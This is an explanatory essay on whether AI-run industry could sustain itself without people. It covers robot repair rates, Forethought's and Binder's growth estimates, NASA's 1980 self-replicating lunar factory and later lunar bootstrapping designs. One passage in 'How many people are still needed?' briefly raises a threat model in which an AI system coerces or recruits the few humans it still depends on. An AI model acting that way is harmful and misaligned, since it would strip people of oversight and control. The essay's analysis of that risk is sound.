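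The survey is ten months old, and robots have probably improved since. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* (2026) reports that the largest models for handling objects are trained with only about 1% as much computing power as the leading models in other fields. They lack data, and robots already at work could collect much more of it.

### Repairs

Lee also worries about the hardware wearing out. A human body can work for decades, but a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't worth buying.

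The robots in an industry without people would only need to repair each other faster than they broke, even if they weren't worth buying. Suppose there are a million robots, each breaks once a week, and each repair takes another robot four hours. If robots work 20 hours a day, about 29,000 of them, or a tolerable 3%, would be busy with repairs. If a repair took 40 hours, 29% would be. If robots couldn't repair each other at all, the industry would have to build a million new ones a week to stay the same size.

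Frequent breakdowns matter much less if robots can swap a motor quickly. It is unclear whether they can, since none of the 14 tasks in Rivière and Denain's survey involves repairing a machine.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of workers know things that aren't in the books, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

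Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this work by then, because automating it is profitable. She adds that future AIs may learn new jobs quickly, by reading the textbooks and then improving at the work through trial and error.

The first reply is weaker for obscure suppliers. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that many components come from industries with less reason to train an AI for each job. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. Lee also suspects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine work and keep people mainly to fix problems, which would make the remaining jobs there among the hardest to learn.

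The AIs would have some time to relearn chipmaking, though, because existing chips would keep working for years after the last chip factory stopped, as long as something kept the power on. The AIs would have to start making new chips before the old ones wore out.

### The last 1% of tasks

Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, because that's cheaper than building a humanoid to do everything. Amazon already works this way with its Vulcan robot arm, which picks thousands of kinds of items from warehouse shelves and calls for a person when it can't handle one.

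The remaining work is also spread out. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its tasks, that person has to be in Chile. Suppose 100,000 mines, power stations and factories each need one hour of human work a day. That is only 12,500 eight-hour jobs, but if the sites are far apart, each needs its own worker, for a total of 100,000 people.

If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder says, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. By then AI would probably have learned the missing tasks. That is a good reason to think a few tasks that only people could do wouldn't prevent very fast growth. But even an industry that had grown 20-fold this way wouldn't be self-sufficient, because it would stop if its workers died.

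### How many people are still needed?

Cotra and Lee agree that weaker milestones would come before full self-sufficiency. Cotra suggests asking how many people a given population of AIs still needs, and whether those people need expert skills or could follow instructions from an AI through an earpiece. Lee thinks a society in which AIs direct people through earpieces might be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but that it would take tens of millions of people. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand people could be enough, alongside millions of robots.

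Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people. Lee didn't dispute this, but neither of them had calculated it. Cotra wants someone to map the whole production chain, showing what people and robots do at each step, and then track how the number of people needed falls. She cares most about when it reaches thousands or hundreds, because an AI system might then be able to coerce or recruit everyone it needed.

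Nobody seems to have made this map. *Explosive growth from substitution* notes that there has been no serious work even on labour's share of the cost of the AI supply chain, which is a simpler figure. A useful map would also show how long each step could run unattended, since a power station that needs one engineer every day is in more danger than one that needs ten engineers once a year. The number of people needed also depends on how many AIs have to keep running. A few AIs powered by one dam and supplied from a warehouse of spare chips might need very few people for a while, without being able to grow.

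### Forethought's three stages

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes how industry might grow in three stages once AI can do all mental work.

1. *AI-directed human labour.* Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI tells them how to do their jobs better. Forethought estimates that this would make workers about twice as productive and firms three times as productive, while office workers moving to manual jobs would double the workforce. Multiplied together and rounded down, that is about ten times today's physical output.
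2. *Fully autonomous robot factories.* Robots and other machines replace the workers. No single robot copies itself, but the factories can together make every machine they contain.
3. *Nanotechnology.* Machines become smaller and smaller, because small things can copy themselves faster.

In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill call the last two stages "autonomous replicators" and "atomically precise manufacturing". Self-replication without people begins only in the second stage. The first stage could make the economy much larger while leaving it just as dependent on people as it is now.

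### Could industry double every year?

The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years. Forethought estimates that in the second stage it might double in about a year, which is also the replication time that NASA assumed for its lunar seed. At that rate, the number of robots would grow 64-fold in six years. Forethought reached the one-year estimate in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and unlimited AI to run it.

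The first estimate compares what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that output went into more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Paying for labour would slow this down, but Forethought thinks that running the factories day and night would more than make up for it. Better management by AI might then make growth two to four times as fast, which would bring the doubling time to a year or less.

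The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes that the robot is built in existing factories that will last perhaps ten years. If the robots had to cover the cost of new factories within two years, the factory part of the price would be five times as high. Forethought therefore raises the estimate to between one and two years, then halves it because AI would replace expensive human engineers and managers.

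The second estimate depends heavily on how good the robots are. A humanoid like UBTECH's, which would need about 20 hours to match a person's eight-hour shift, would take two and a half years to earn $100,000, even without paying for a new factory. Forethought puts less weight on this method, and its conclusions vary from "on the order of a year" in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

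Forethought also expects doublings to get faster as manufacturers gain experience. Across the economy, costs halve after production doubles about three times. If robots followed that pattern, and growth sped up twofold each time costs halved, the first three doublings would take a year each, the next three six months each, and so on. Thirty doublings, or a billion-fold increase, would take just under six years instead of thirty. Forethought thinks sunlight could power roughly that many humanoids. The last three doublings would take less than a day each, which is hard to believe for anything resembling today's factories. Forethought warns that a single type of machine that improved more slowly could hold back all the others.

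### A calculation with 402 industries

Forethought's first method treats all manufacturing as if it made factories, although much of it makes things like soap and breakfast cereal. It also leaves out mines and power plants. Binder avoids both problems by using the US government's tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others.

Wassily Leontief developed this kind of table in the 1930s to study how industries depend on each other. Von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it makes all its own inputs. Binder combines Leontief's table with von Neumann's method. For example, an economy might have two kinds of machine, builders and generators. Each builder makes one machine of either kind per year and needs one generator to power it. If builders needed no power, their number would double every year. But half of the machines they make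 have to be generators, so the number of builders grows by only 50% a year and takes about 1.7 years to double.

Binder uses the real tables from 2017, replaces workers with robots, and finds that output could double roughly every year. Allowing for construction time, it could still double in well under two years. The result would barely change even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, because they are a small part of total output.

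Reaching that speed would take a while because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and not enough machinery and metal, Binder explains in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Energy is the tightest limit, he writes, because power plants take longer than anything else to produce enough to replace themselves.

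### Objections

Both estimates assume that nearly everything the economy produces goes into further growth. Forethought conceded, in the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, that people now reinvest only about 20% of output, and that doublings would take five times as long if this continued. A one-year doubling would then take five years, only slightly less than the six years that the last doubling of robots took. Binder replies that people reinvest so little today because there would be no workers for the extra factories. If an automated economy reinvested half its output, it would double every 20 months.

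Binder thinks scarcer minerals would not slow growth by much, even if mining became much more expensive, because mining is only about 1% of output. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years at today's costs.

An industry can double in less time than it takes to open a mine, but it has to build for its future size. If a mine takes three years to open and the industry doubles every year, it has to start building mines for an economy eight times its present size, which ties up a lot of labour and equipment.

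A more basic objection is that these calculations show only what is possible. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows "very little about its likelihood". That seems right, since the tables can't show whether robots will learn to assemble furniture. Fast growth in robot numbers also wouldn't show that people had become unnecessary. Denain and Rivière think that production of four-legged robots could double every five to eight months in a surge, with people still running the factories.

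Governments might also refuse to allow such an industry. Binder doubts that refusals would last, because an automated economy could be built "almost anywhere" and any country that permitted one would soon be far richer than its neighbours. This may be true of steel mills and robot factories, but it is less convincing for advanced chips, since AI companies already depend on a single manufacturer, TSMC, that can't expand fast enough for them. A country that allowed automated industry would still have to buy these chips or learn to make them.

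## NASA's 1980 design for a self-replicating lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA team spent about ten weeks designing a lunar factory that would make everything it contained, including its computer chips. Without the ability to make chips, the factory would have to wait for a rocket to deliver them.

The team met at the University of Santa Clara in California and included Robert Freitas, who later co-wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Sending people to build and run a lunar factory would be expensive and dangerous. According to NASA, even an automatic factory would eventually use up the local minerals, break down or become obsolete, and people would then have to rebuild it on site. The team hoped to avoid most of this with a factory that could build its own successors.

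### Copying whole or growing

The team worked out two designs, which *Feasibility*, a section of its report, calls unit replication and unit growth.

A unit replication system builds a complete, separate copy of itself, as an organism does. Georg von Tiesenhausen and Wesley Darbro designed one that is a whole factory. One plant turns soil into bars, sheets and castings, and a second plant turns these into parts. Some parts go to a production plant that makes useful goods. The rest go to a "universal constructor", a set of fixed and mobile machines that builds the next factory, gives it a copy of the instructions and hands over control. Each factory makes three copies and then switches to making goods. Building all three at once gives 40 factories after three generations (1 + 3 + 9 + 27), while building them one after another gives 326 after nine rounds. The design might need gigawatts of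 power, from solar panels covering tens of square kilometres.

In unit growth, a factory of specialised machines gets bigger. Freitas's design, the Lunar Manufacturing Facility (LMF), starts as a 100-tonne seed that unfolds into a disc 120 metres across and expands outwards. Once it is large enough, it can switch to making goods. It can also build new seeds and send them to places with fresh soil.

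The team noticed that the two designs were becoming more alike. Both need the same three main plants, for processing materials, making parts and assembling them, and both grow exponentially. They now differ mostly in whether the new machinery is separate from the old. A disc that has doubled its machinery is equivalent to two factories, but one accident could destroy all of it.

### A seed of 100 tonnes

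The team chose a 100-tonne seed partly because four Apollo missions could, very roughly, have delivered that much to the Moon. A much smaller seed would also have needed different machines. For example, the smallest practical version of the acid-processing plant weighs about a tonne, and the seed contains two plants of 1.25 tonnes each. The team assumed a replication time of one year, then estimated how much machinery it would take to produce 100 tonnes a year.

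| Subsystem | Task | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | Help mobile robots find their position | 1 |
| Paving robots | Melt soil into slabs for the factory floor | 12 |
| Mining robots | Dig, haul and level soil | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | Separate soil into elements and make chemicals | 15.3–76.4 |
| Parts fabrication | Cast and finish parts | 0.1–20 |
| Electronics fabrication | Make chips and other electronics | 3 |
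| Assembly robots | Join parts together | 0.1–1.2 |
| Warehouse | Store parts | 1 |
| Transport vehicles | Move parts around the factory | 1 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | Install and repair machines | 4 |
| Central computer | Run the factory | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | Supply power | 22 |
| **Total given in the report** | | **63.1–145.6** |

The total leaves out the electronics plant, which an appendix puts at 7 tonnes instead of 3. The other figures are rough too, because the team scaled many of them from earlier designs for quite different plants. At the top of the range, a seed that produced 100 tonnes a year would take about a year and a half to copy itself.

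The solar canopy is a roof of solar cells 3 to 4 metres above the factory floor. If it covered the whole disc and the cells were 15% efficient, it would supply about 2.3 megawatts with the Sun overhead. That is enough for the 1.7 megawatts the team expected the seed to need, but not for the 11.5 megawatts at the top of the team's estimates.

After landing, the robots would put up temporary solar panels, set out three beacons, level the ground and start paving. They would then move the computer to the centre of the floor and build the canopy and the factory around it. All this would take a year.

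In its growth table, the team counts each of these working years as two calendar years, presumably because solar-powered machines would stop during the two-week lunar night. So the first factory would take about two calendar years to set up and another two to copy itself.

The table shows 512 factories after ten working years, producing 51,200 tonnes a year. The team also calculated a faster case, in which all existing machines help build the next factory and each new one joins in as soon as it is finished. This works like interest that compounds continuously instead of once a year, and gives the equivalent of 12,367 factories and 1.2 million tonnes a year. According to the report's text, output could reach about a million tonnes "in just 10 years", but based on its table this would take 20 calendar years, even in the faster case.

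### From the pit to a finished part

The team assumed that a typical part would weigh 100 grams. An aluminium housing for a small robot joint could be one such part. The appendices *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* and *LMF Assembly Sector* describe how the factory would make it.

1. A mining robot, which looks like a front loader, digs soil from a circular pit around the factory and tips it into a hopper. About 1.5 kilograms of soil contain enough aluminium for the housing.
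2. Magnets pull out grains of metallic iron, which make up about 0.5% of the soil. If the next step needs a particular mineral, the factory mixes the powdered soil with a liquid and separates the minerals with an electric field.
3. Hydrofluoric acid converts the metals into fluorides, and the silicon leaves as a gas. Further chemical steps separate the fluorides from each other. Sodium then removes the fluorine from the aluminium, and the factory recycles the sodium.
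4. A casting robot presses a pattern of the housing into wet plaster, or carves the shape if it has no pattern. It works in a chamber filled with nitrogen, because the water in the plaster would boil away in a vacuum. Molten aluminium fills the mould and hardens, and the factory breaks up the plaster to use it again.
5. A laser trims and smooths the housing if necessary. The team expected only about 10% of parts to need this.
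6. A vehicle takes the housing to the warehouse or to the assembly robots, which fit it together with the other parts of the joint. After an inspection, a mobile robot installs the joint in a new machine.

The mining robots return the waste to the inner edge of the pit, where the paving robots can cover it as the factory expands.

The factory makes wire from aluminium and uses no copper. It deposits aluminium vapour as a thin sheet, slices the sheet into strips with a laser and wraps the strips in threads spun from molten rock.

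If each part weighed 100 grams, the seed would contain about a million parts. The casting robot would have to produce moulds for 100 parts every 52 minutes, and the assembly robots would have to fit a part about every 30 seconds. In 1980, a laboratory robot could already put together 17 parts in 162 seconds, or one every 9.5 seconds, but it repeated a single task, while the lunar robots would have to handle around a thousand kinds of part.

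### Every part, enough parts, fast enough

The team set three tests for closure, the degree to which the factory supplies its own needs:

- *Qualitative closure*: can the factory make every kind of part?
- *Quantitative closure*: can it make enough of each?
- *Throughput closure*: can it make them fast enough?

The designers would repeat the tests whenever they added a machine to fill a gap. After closing all the gaps, they would remove any excess capacity.

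The team made the most progress on materials. It listed the elements that the machines would contain, added the chemicals needed to extract those elements, then the chemicals needed to make those chemicals, and continued until there were no new ones to add. The final list had 18 elements, compared with the 84 that industry on Earth commonly uses.

The team had only a plausibility argument that the factory could make its own parts. A proper test would have required a list of every part in the factory, and *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* estimates that this would take tens of thousands of hours of work. The team instead took a list of common machine parts and argued that casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser cutting could make most of them. The examples include bolts, springs, shafts and pipes, but no ball bearings or sensors.

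Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro argued more generally that because all existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, a finite number of machines must be enough to make them. This is true, but all the machines in the world are also a finite set, so the argument doesn't show that the necessary ones would have a combined mass of 100 tonnes or less. The team acknowledged that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set could be.

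To test quantities, the team calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of new machinery. For a single element, this *extraction ratio* is

R = share of the element in the machinery ÷ (share in the soil × fraction recovered)

Suppose copper made up 1% of the machinery. Lunar soil contains 14.4 parts per million of copper, and the team assumed that the factory would recover 93% of each element, so R would be about 750. The factory can extract all the elements from the same soil, so the element with the highest R determines how much it has to dig.

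| Mix of elements in the machinery | R for full closure | Soil for a 100-tonne copy (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 84 elements, as in US industry | 2,984 | 298,400 |
| 28 elements, a simpler estimate of what people use | 1,631 | 163,100 |
| 18 elements, as in the LMF | 45 | 4,500 |

The ratio also determines how fast the factory can copy itself. Freitas had earlier designed a system to extract 84 elements from asteroid material. Its ratio was 26,800, and it would have needed 500 years to make one copy. The team used a ratio of 40 for the LMF, which means digging about 11 tonnes of soil per working day.

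Hydrogen would be the scarcest ingredient. At a ratio of 40, the soil processed in a year contains about 200 kilograms of it, and the team's plan uses all of it, including 5% for leaks and other losses. A large leak could stop the factory from making a full copy. The team suggested looking for soil with more hydrogen, processing more soil, using less hydrogen, accepting slower replication or importing a little hydrogen from Earth.

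According to Freitas and Merkle, the goal was 100% closure in materials, parts and energy, though not necessarily in information. With any of the three mixes in the table, the factory could obtain more than 90% of its material from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery, but the last few per cent are very expensive. Freitas and Zachary (1981) concluded that it might be more economical to settle for 90–95% closure and import the remaining 5 to 10 tonnes of each 100-tonne copy. They suggested that imports might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

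These percentages measure the mass of elements that the factory could extract, but not its ability to turn them into working parts. A factory with plenty of silicon and iron has the main materials for chips and bearings, but it may still have to import the finished parts.

### A robot that builds a robot, then starts from ore

The team also proposed a sequence of demonstrations on Earth, which is an early list of steps towards full self-replication.

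| Phase | What people supply | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Finished parts and subassemblies | Assemble a copy, give it a copy of the program and switch it on |
| B | More kinds of finished parts | Assemble other useful products as well |
| C | Metal bars, sheets and ingots | Make all the parts, including those of the machines that make parts |
| D | Ore and soil | Extract and refine the materials too |

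Phase B makes the robot more useful but no more independent. Phase C adds fabrication to assembly, and Phase D adds extraction. None of the phases requires the robot to generate its own power. The team treated control separately, and NASA's *Conclusions and Recommendations* proposes moving in stages from teleoperation to full automation.

The step from Phase A to Phase C is very large, but NASA's *Realization* describes a way to divide it into smaller steps. The robot would begin with large pieces, such as circuit cards and complete arm joints. Engineers would then teach it to assemble these pieces from smaller components, such as chips, motors, bearings and gears. After that, it would build the machines that make the components.

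Freitas and Merkle describe the first demonstration. About two dozen subassemblies are in known positions. The robot bolts a base to the floor, inserts the circuit cards, and adds the waist, shoulder, arm, wrist and camera. It plugs in the power cord, copies its software onto a diskette, puts the diskette into the new robot's computer and presses the start button. The job has 20 steps and takes less than an hour. The second robot then builds a third, a "fertility test" that the Johns Hopkins robots later passed.

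The team had in mind a robot like the PUMA, an industrial arm with about 500 parts. Two dozen subassemblies would average about 20 parts each, so most of the assembly would be finished before the demonstration began. Even so, the team expected the demonstration to take five years and cost $5–50 million in 1980 dollars. Charles Spalding, who worked for the PUMA's manufacturer, Unimation, agreed that five years would probably be enough. The arms would need redesigning so that similar arms could assemble them. According to *Complexity And Level Of Detail In Robot Programming*, programming one arm to build another was also "not a trivial task", because the program has to control each small movement of every motor.

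NASA doesn't seem to have carried out any of the phases. Freitas and Merkle credit the Johns Hopkins robots with achieving a significant portion of the first demonstration 22 years later, but those robots had four pieces instead of two dozen, and each copy received its program ready-made. Nobody appears to have completed Phase C or D. RepRap does part of Phase C but can't do the assembly that Phase A requires, so machines don't have to follow the phases in order, though the order is reasonable for one research programme.

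### Chips and repairs

Chip manufacture is probably the most serious objection to the design. The team had a good answer on raw materials. The soil dug in a year would contain about 4 kilograms of boron, which is added to silicon in tiny amounts to change how it conducts, enough for at least a tonne of chips. But the team hadn't thoroughly investigated how to purify the silicon, and the 7-tonne figure for the chip plant came from a private communication. *LMF Assembly Sector* describes robotic assembly of electronics as "considerably beyond the state-of-the-art" and says that few if any systems could test circuits automatically.

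Factories on Earth now do both routinely. Computers have also improved enormously. The team estimated that a complete description of the factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a phone. But modern chips are much harder to make than those of 1980. If the factory needed modern AI to run without people, it couldn't copy its own computer with a plant that made only simple chips.

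*Are self replicating machines feasible* instead proposes 3D-printing motors and their control electronics from materials found on the Moon. It describes only preliminary attempts.

Repairs could be just as difficult. The acid plant alone has 34 main units and 111 pipe junctions, each with at least one valve. A fairly simple computer could run it in normal conditions, but mobile robots would have to find and fix burst pipes, leaks and explosion damage. Moving parts might also seize, because clean metal surfaces can weld together in a vacuum. The team suggested sealing machines in with a little oxygen, adding lubricants, or coating the parts with ceramic or basalt.

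The seed has four mobile assembly and repair robots, each weighing a tonne. A British starship study implied that a single one-tonne robot could look after 100 tonnes of machinery for a century, and the team quadrupled the number of robots to be cautious. If just 1% of the factory's million parts failed each year, the replacements would take up only 1% of its output, but the robots would have to deal with about 27 failures a day, or about seven each. They would also have to install a second factory's worth of machines within the year.

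By 1980, nobody had tried to build such a robot. General Motors had decided that assembling whole cars automatically was too complex for the time being, and its most advanced experiment was a robot that mounted wheels. The team wrote that repair robots needed much more research before anyone could practically attempt the factory. If the factory couldn't run by itself, people could operate it from Earth, supervise it while its computer did the routine work, or live at the factory and help it replicate.

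## Lunar industry that starts simple and imports its electronics

NASA's team wanted its 100-tonne seed to be able to copy itself, with few or no imports, as soon as the robots had set it up. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, drop that requirement. They would land a small set of machines that can't copy itself and use it to build a larger but cruder set from lunar soil. Each later generation would build a better one, and Earth would supply electronics until the lunar machines could make their own.

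The first set of machines weighs 7.7 tonnes. It has five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. Together the printers produce 4 kilograms of parts an hour, so printing 7.7 tonnes would take about 80 days without a break. But the machines have power only 70% of the time, and their replacements are 2.5 times as heavy, so the job would take about nine months.

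The replacements are heavy because the refinery at first makes "mongrel alloys", Metzger and colleagues' term for mixtures of metals that are weaker than steel or aluminium from Earth, so parts made from them have to be thicker. Metzger and colleagues compare the plan to starting with machines from the 1700s and working up to those of the 2000s within a few decades. They think this could go much faster than the first time because engineers on Earth already know how to make the later machines.

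| Generation | What it can make | What Earth still sends | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Complete machines | People on Earth or at a lunar outpost |
| 2.0 | The same, less efficiently but in larger amounts | Robots, boxes of electronics | People on Earth |
| 2.5 | Also plastics, rubber, some chemicals, crude electronic components | Robots, boxes of electronics | People on Earth |
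| 3.0 | Also simple fabrics, circuit boards, the robots' frames | Chips, and the robots' cameras, computers, motors and sensors | People on Earth, with experiments in autonomy |
| 4.0 | Also advanced materials and large equipment, such as chipmaking machines | About 5% of the electronics | Machines under close supervision, with some teleoperation |
| 5.0 | Also chips and complete robots | About 1% of the electronics | Machines under loose supervision |
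| 6.0 | Everything | Nothing | Machines, almost entirely |

These generations seem to be the closest published equivalent to a set of intermediate levels for lunar industry. NASA's four phases were demonstrations on Earth, and they depended only on what people handed to the robot. Metzger and colleagues also specify what the industry imports and who runs it. The columns improve together in the plan, but they might not in practice. For example, an industry could run itself almost entirely and still import every chip.

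Metzger and colleagues avoid calling their industry a "self-replicator" because each generation builds something more advanced than itself, not a copy, and the machines don't have to stay together. For example, a single laboratory could make chips for every site on the Moon.

### Twelve tonnes or forty-one

Metzger and colleagues modelled the plan in a spreadsheet, with a new generation every two years. They compared machines that work at full speed with machines that pause for half the time, which leaves time for experiments and for slow robots to catch up with the assembly.

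| | Full speed | Half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Total mass landed from Earth | 41 tonnes | 12 tonnes |
| Mass of the industry at the end | Up to 40,000 tonnes | 156 tonnes |
| Humanoid robots at the end | Up to 100,000 | 60 |

Generation 6.0 would be ready about 12 years after the first landing if every generation stayed on schedule. Metzger and colleagues allow about 20 years for the 12-tonne plan and expect its benefits to arrive eight years later than the faster plan's.

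Halving the speed makes the final industry about 250 times smaller, because the loss compounds with each generation. But it also cuts the landed mass by 70%. The slower industry stays at around 100 tonnes until it can make its own electronics and only then grows quickly, so it needs few imports.

Sending 12 tonnes instead of a 100-tonne seed would cut the launch cost from $4 billion to about $0.5 billion, assuming a price of $10,000 per kilogram to low Earth orbit and 4 kilograms launched for each kilogram landed. Neither figure covers the trip from orbit to the Moon, developing the machines or paying the people who operate them.

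The results depend heavily on a few assumptions:

- *Printing speed.* Each printer makes 0.5 kilograms an hour, three to five times what commercial printers managed when the paper was written. With slower ones, a generation could take as long as ten years. Adding printers helps only up to a point, because the industry has to copy the printers too. A 300-kilogram printer that makes 0.1 kilograms an hour, 70% of the time, needs about six months to print its own mass.
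- *Sunlight.* The 70% figure requires a site near one of the poles, on high ground that is almost always lit. Nearer the equator, the machines would have power 40% of the time, and the industry would end up less than a tenth as large.
- *Robot speed.* An average machine takes a robot four weeks to assemble at first, and eight weeks by the last generation. If robots took three times as long, Earth would have to land about 83 tonnes, mostly to provide more robots, or else let the project run six to eight years longer.

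A larger assumption is that the machines improve at all. Metzger and colleagues enter the improvement into the spreadsheet as a "crudeness factor" that falls from 2.5 to 1.5 and then to 1. Varying the other numbers can show how fast the industry would grow if it made better alloys and started making chips, but not whether it could do either.

### What the last 1% costs

Metzger and colleagues insist on full closure because imports grow as fast as the industry does. Suppose a seed of mass M doubles n times. The industry then weighs 2ⁿM, of which (2ⁿ − 1)M is new. If the industry makes a fraction c of each new tonne, Earth has to supply the rest:

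total imports = (1 − c)(2ⁿ − 1)M

The table applies this to a 100-tonne seed that doubles ten times, which adds 102,300 tonnes of machinery.

| Closure by mass | Total imports (tonnes) | Imports during the last doubling (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,230 | 5,120 |
| 99% | 1,023 | 512 |
| 99.9% | 102 | 51 |

Even at 99% closure, the imports weigh ten times as much as the original seed. Each doubling needs about as much imported mass as all the previous ones together, so cutting the imported share by a factor of ten would allow only about three more doublings for the same mass of imports. If rockets could deliver only 100 tonnes a year, an industry with 99% closure could add at most 10,000 tonnes a year, however many machines it had.

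Pineda, the designer who aimed for 99%, told Freitas and Merkle that the rest "wouldn't be prohibitively expensive to import". That is true at first. In Pineda's plan, one factory becomes 16, and if each weighed 100 tonnes, the 15 new ones would need only 15 tonnes of imports in total. The thousandth factory would cost no more than the second, but by then someone would have to supply imports for hundreds of factories at once.

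Closure can rise as the industry grows, which is the best argument for starting small. Suppose the same 100-tonne seed has 90% closure for its first three doublings, 99% for the next three and 100% for the last four. It imports 70 tonnes in the first stage, 56 in the second and nothing in the third. The total is 126 tonnes, about an eighth of what it would need with 99% closure throughout. Low closure requires few imports while the industry is small, so it makes sense to raise closure first and grow later.

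The formula can overstate how self-sufficient crude machines are, however, because their extra weight reduces the imported share of the total. Electronics make up about 390 kilograms, or 5%, of the first 7.7-tonne set. If the next set needs the same electronics but everything else is 2.5 times as heavy, that share falls to about 2%. Closure by mass then rises from 95% to 98%, although Earth still sends 390 kilograms per set.

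### Casting instead of lasers

A factory can also import less by using only machines it can make. Gregory Chirikjian, whose group built the Johns Hopkins robots, took this approach in a 2002 design for a lunar factory. Freitas and Merkle explain that he kept NASA's casting but not its lasers, because a factory that relies on lasers must also be able to make them. Casting needs only moulds, and the factory can use a casting to shape the next mould.

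The factory has four main parts:

1. Robots with interchangeable tools dig soil, carry materials and assemble everything, including more robots.
2. A refinery melts the soil, removes the oxygen, and pours the separated metals into moulds of baked soil.
3. Solar cells and mirrors supply electricity and heat.
4. An electromagnetic gun fires finished factories, packed in iron cases, to other places on the Moon.

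The gun consists of many identical sections, so only one has to come from Earth, and the robots copy it to make the rest. Landing looks harder, because the Moon has no air to slow the factory down. A factory shot 100 kilometres away would hit the ground at about 400 metres a second, and Freitas and Merkle mention no way of braking it.

In a follow-up study for NASA in 2003 and 2004, Chirikjian proposed landing two robots, a small furnace, moulds, mirrors and solar panels, with a total mass of 5 to 10 tonnes. The robots, steered by people on Earth, would build the full factory, which would cover about a square kilometre. Their controls would use electromechanical relays and vacuum tubes, the glass devices that computers used before transistors. Chirikjian's group assembled a simple actuator from castable shapes and molten metal, using substitutes for lunar materials, and partly demonstrated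 a way of sorting soil without water. Chirikjian concluded that such a factory could be feasible within 10 to 40 years.

Pineda simplified the robots' work as well as their parts. Robots inside that factory run on rails, so a robot's position is a single number, its distance along the track.

### Ellery's printed motors and vacuum tubes

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa who wrote *Are self replicating machines feasible*, has pursued this approach for longer than most. *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines* (2024) starts with a list of materials available on the Moon, then works out how to extract and purify them, and finally how to print the main components. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024) proposes a 10-tonne seed that would grow to 100 tonnes before making copies.

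The list excludes many ordinary engineering parts and materials. Ellery's *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* (2017) replaces chips with vacuum tubes, rare-earth magnets with electromagnets, copper wire with nickel or an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt, and most plastics with silicone. Even this shorter list isn't easy to supply, because some of the metals would have to come from asteroids buried under the Moon's surface.

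Ellery's group has built parts of this system, but nothing close to the whole.

| Part | Built or tested | Only designed, or still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | Metal of about 99% purity, and wire made from it | A plant that runs on real lunar soil and recovers all its chemicals |
| Motors | A motor with every part printed, assembled by hand | A useful motor made from lunar materials and assembled by robots |
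| Control | A two-neuron circuit that steers a small rover around obstacles | A printed computer |
| Vacuum tubes | Computer simulations of a microwave tube | A working printed tube |
| Complete machine | Nothing yet | The 10-tonne seed |

The group has made the most progress with aluminium. Walls, Ellery and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Demonstration of the Electrochemical Reduction of a Lunar Highland Simulant*, describe a process for anorthite, the mineral that makes up most of the Moon's bright highlands. Magnets first pull out the iron-rich grains. Hot hydrochloric acid then breaks up the anorthite, and heating one of the products gives alumina, or aluminium oxide:

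CaAl₂Si₂O₈ + 8 HCl + 8 H₂O → CaCl₂ + 2 AlCl₃·6H₂O + 2 SiO₂

2 AlCl₃·6H₂O → Al₂O₃ + 6 HCl + 9 H₂O

Finally, an electric current removes the oxygen from the alumina in a bath of molten calcium chloride (the CaCl₂ from the first reaction). The process avoids the fluorine compound that aluminium smelters on Earth use, because fluorine is very scarce on the Moon.

*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes a lunar "industrial ecology" that recycles all its reagents by having each process use what another leaves over. In the two reactions, all the hydrogen comes back as acid or water, but two of every eight chlorine atoms end up in the calcium chloride. The bath needs some calcium chloride, but not a fresh supply for every batch. Unless the factory could recover the chlorine from the calcium chloride, it would have to import about 1.3 kilograms of chlorine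 for each kilogram of aluminium it made.

The best results in the experiments came from pellets of alumina that was already 99.9% pure. When Walls and colleagues used treated imitation soil instead, only some of the particles turned into metal. They also used graphite in the electrodes, although carbon is scarce in lunar soil. *Building Out a Self-Sufficient Industrial Ecology from Aluminium Production on the Moon* (Ellery, 2025) reports that the group has since made aluminium wire from imitation soil in the laboratory. At another university, Ortega et al. used a similar process on anorthite and got lumps of metal that were more than 85% aluminium (*Extraction of Aluminum from Lunar Regolith Through Molten Salt Electrolysis*).

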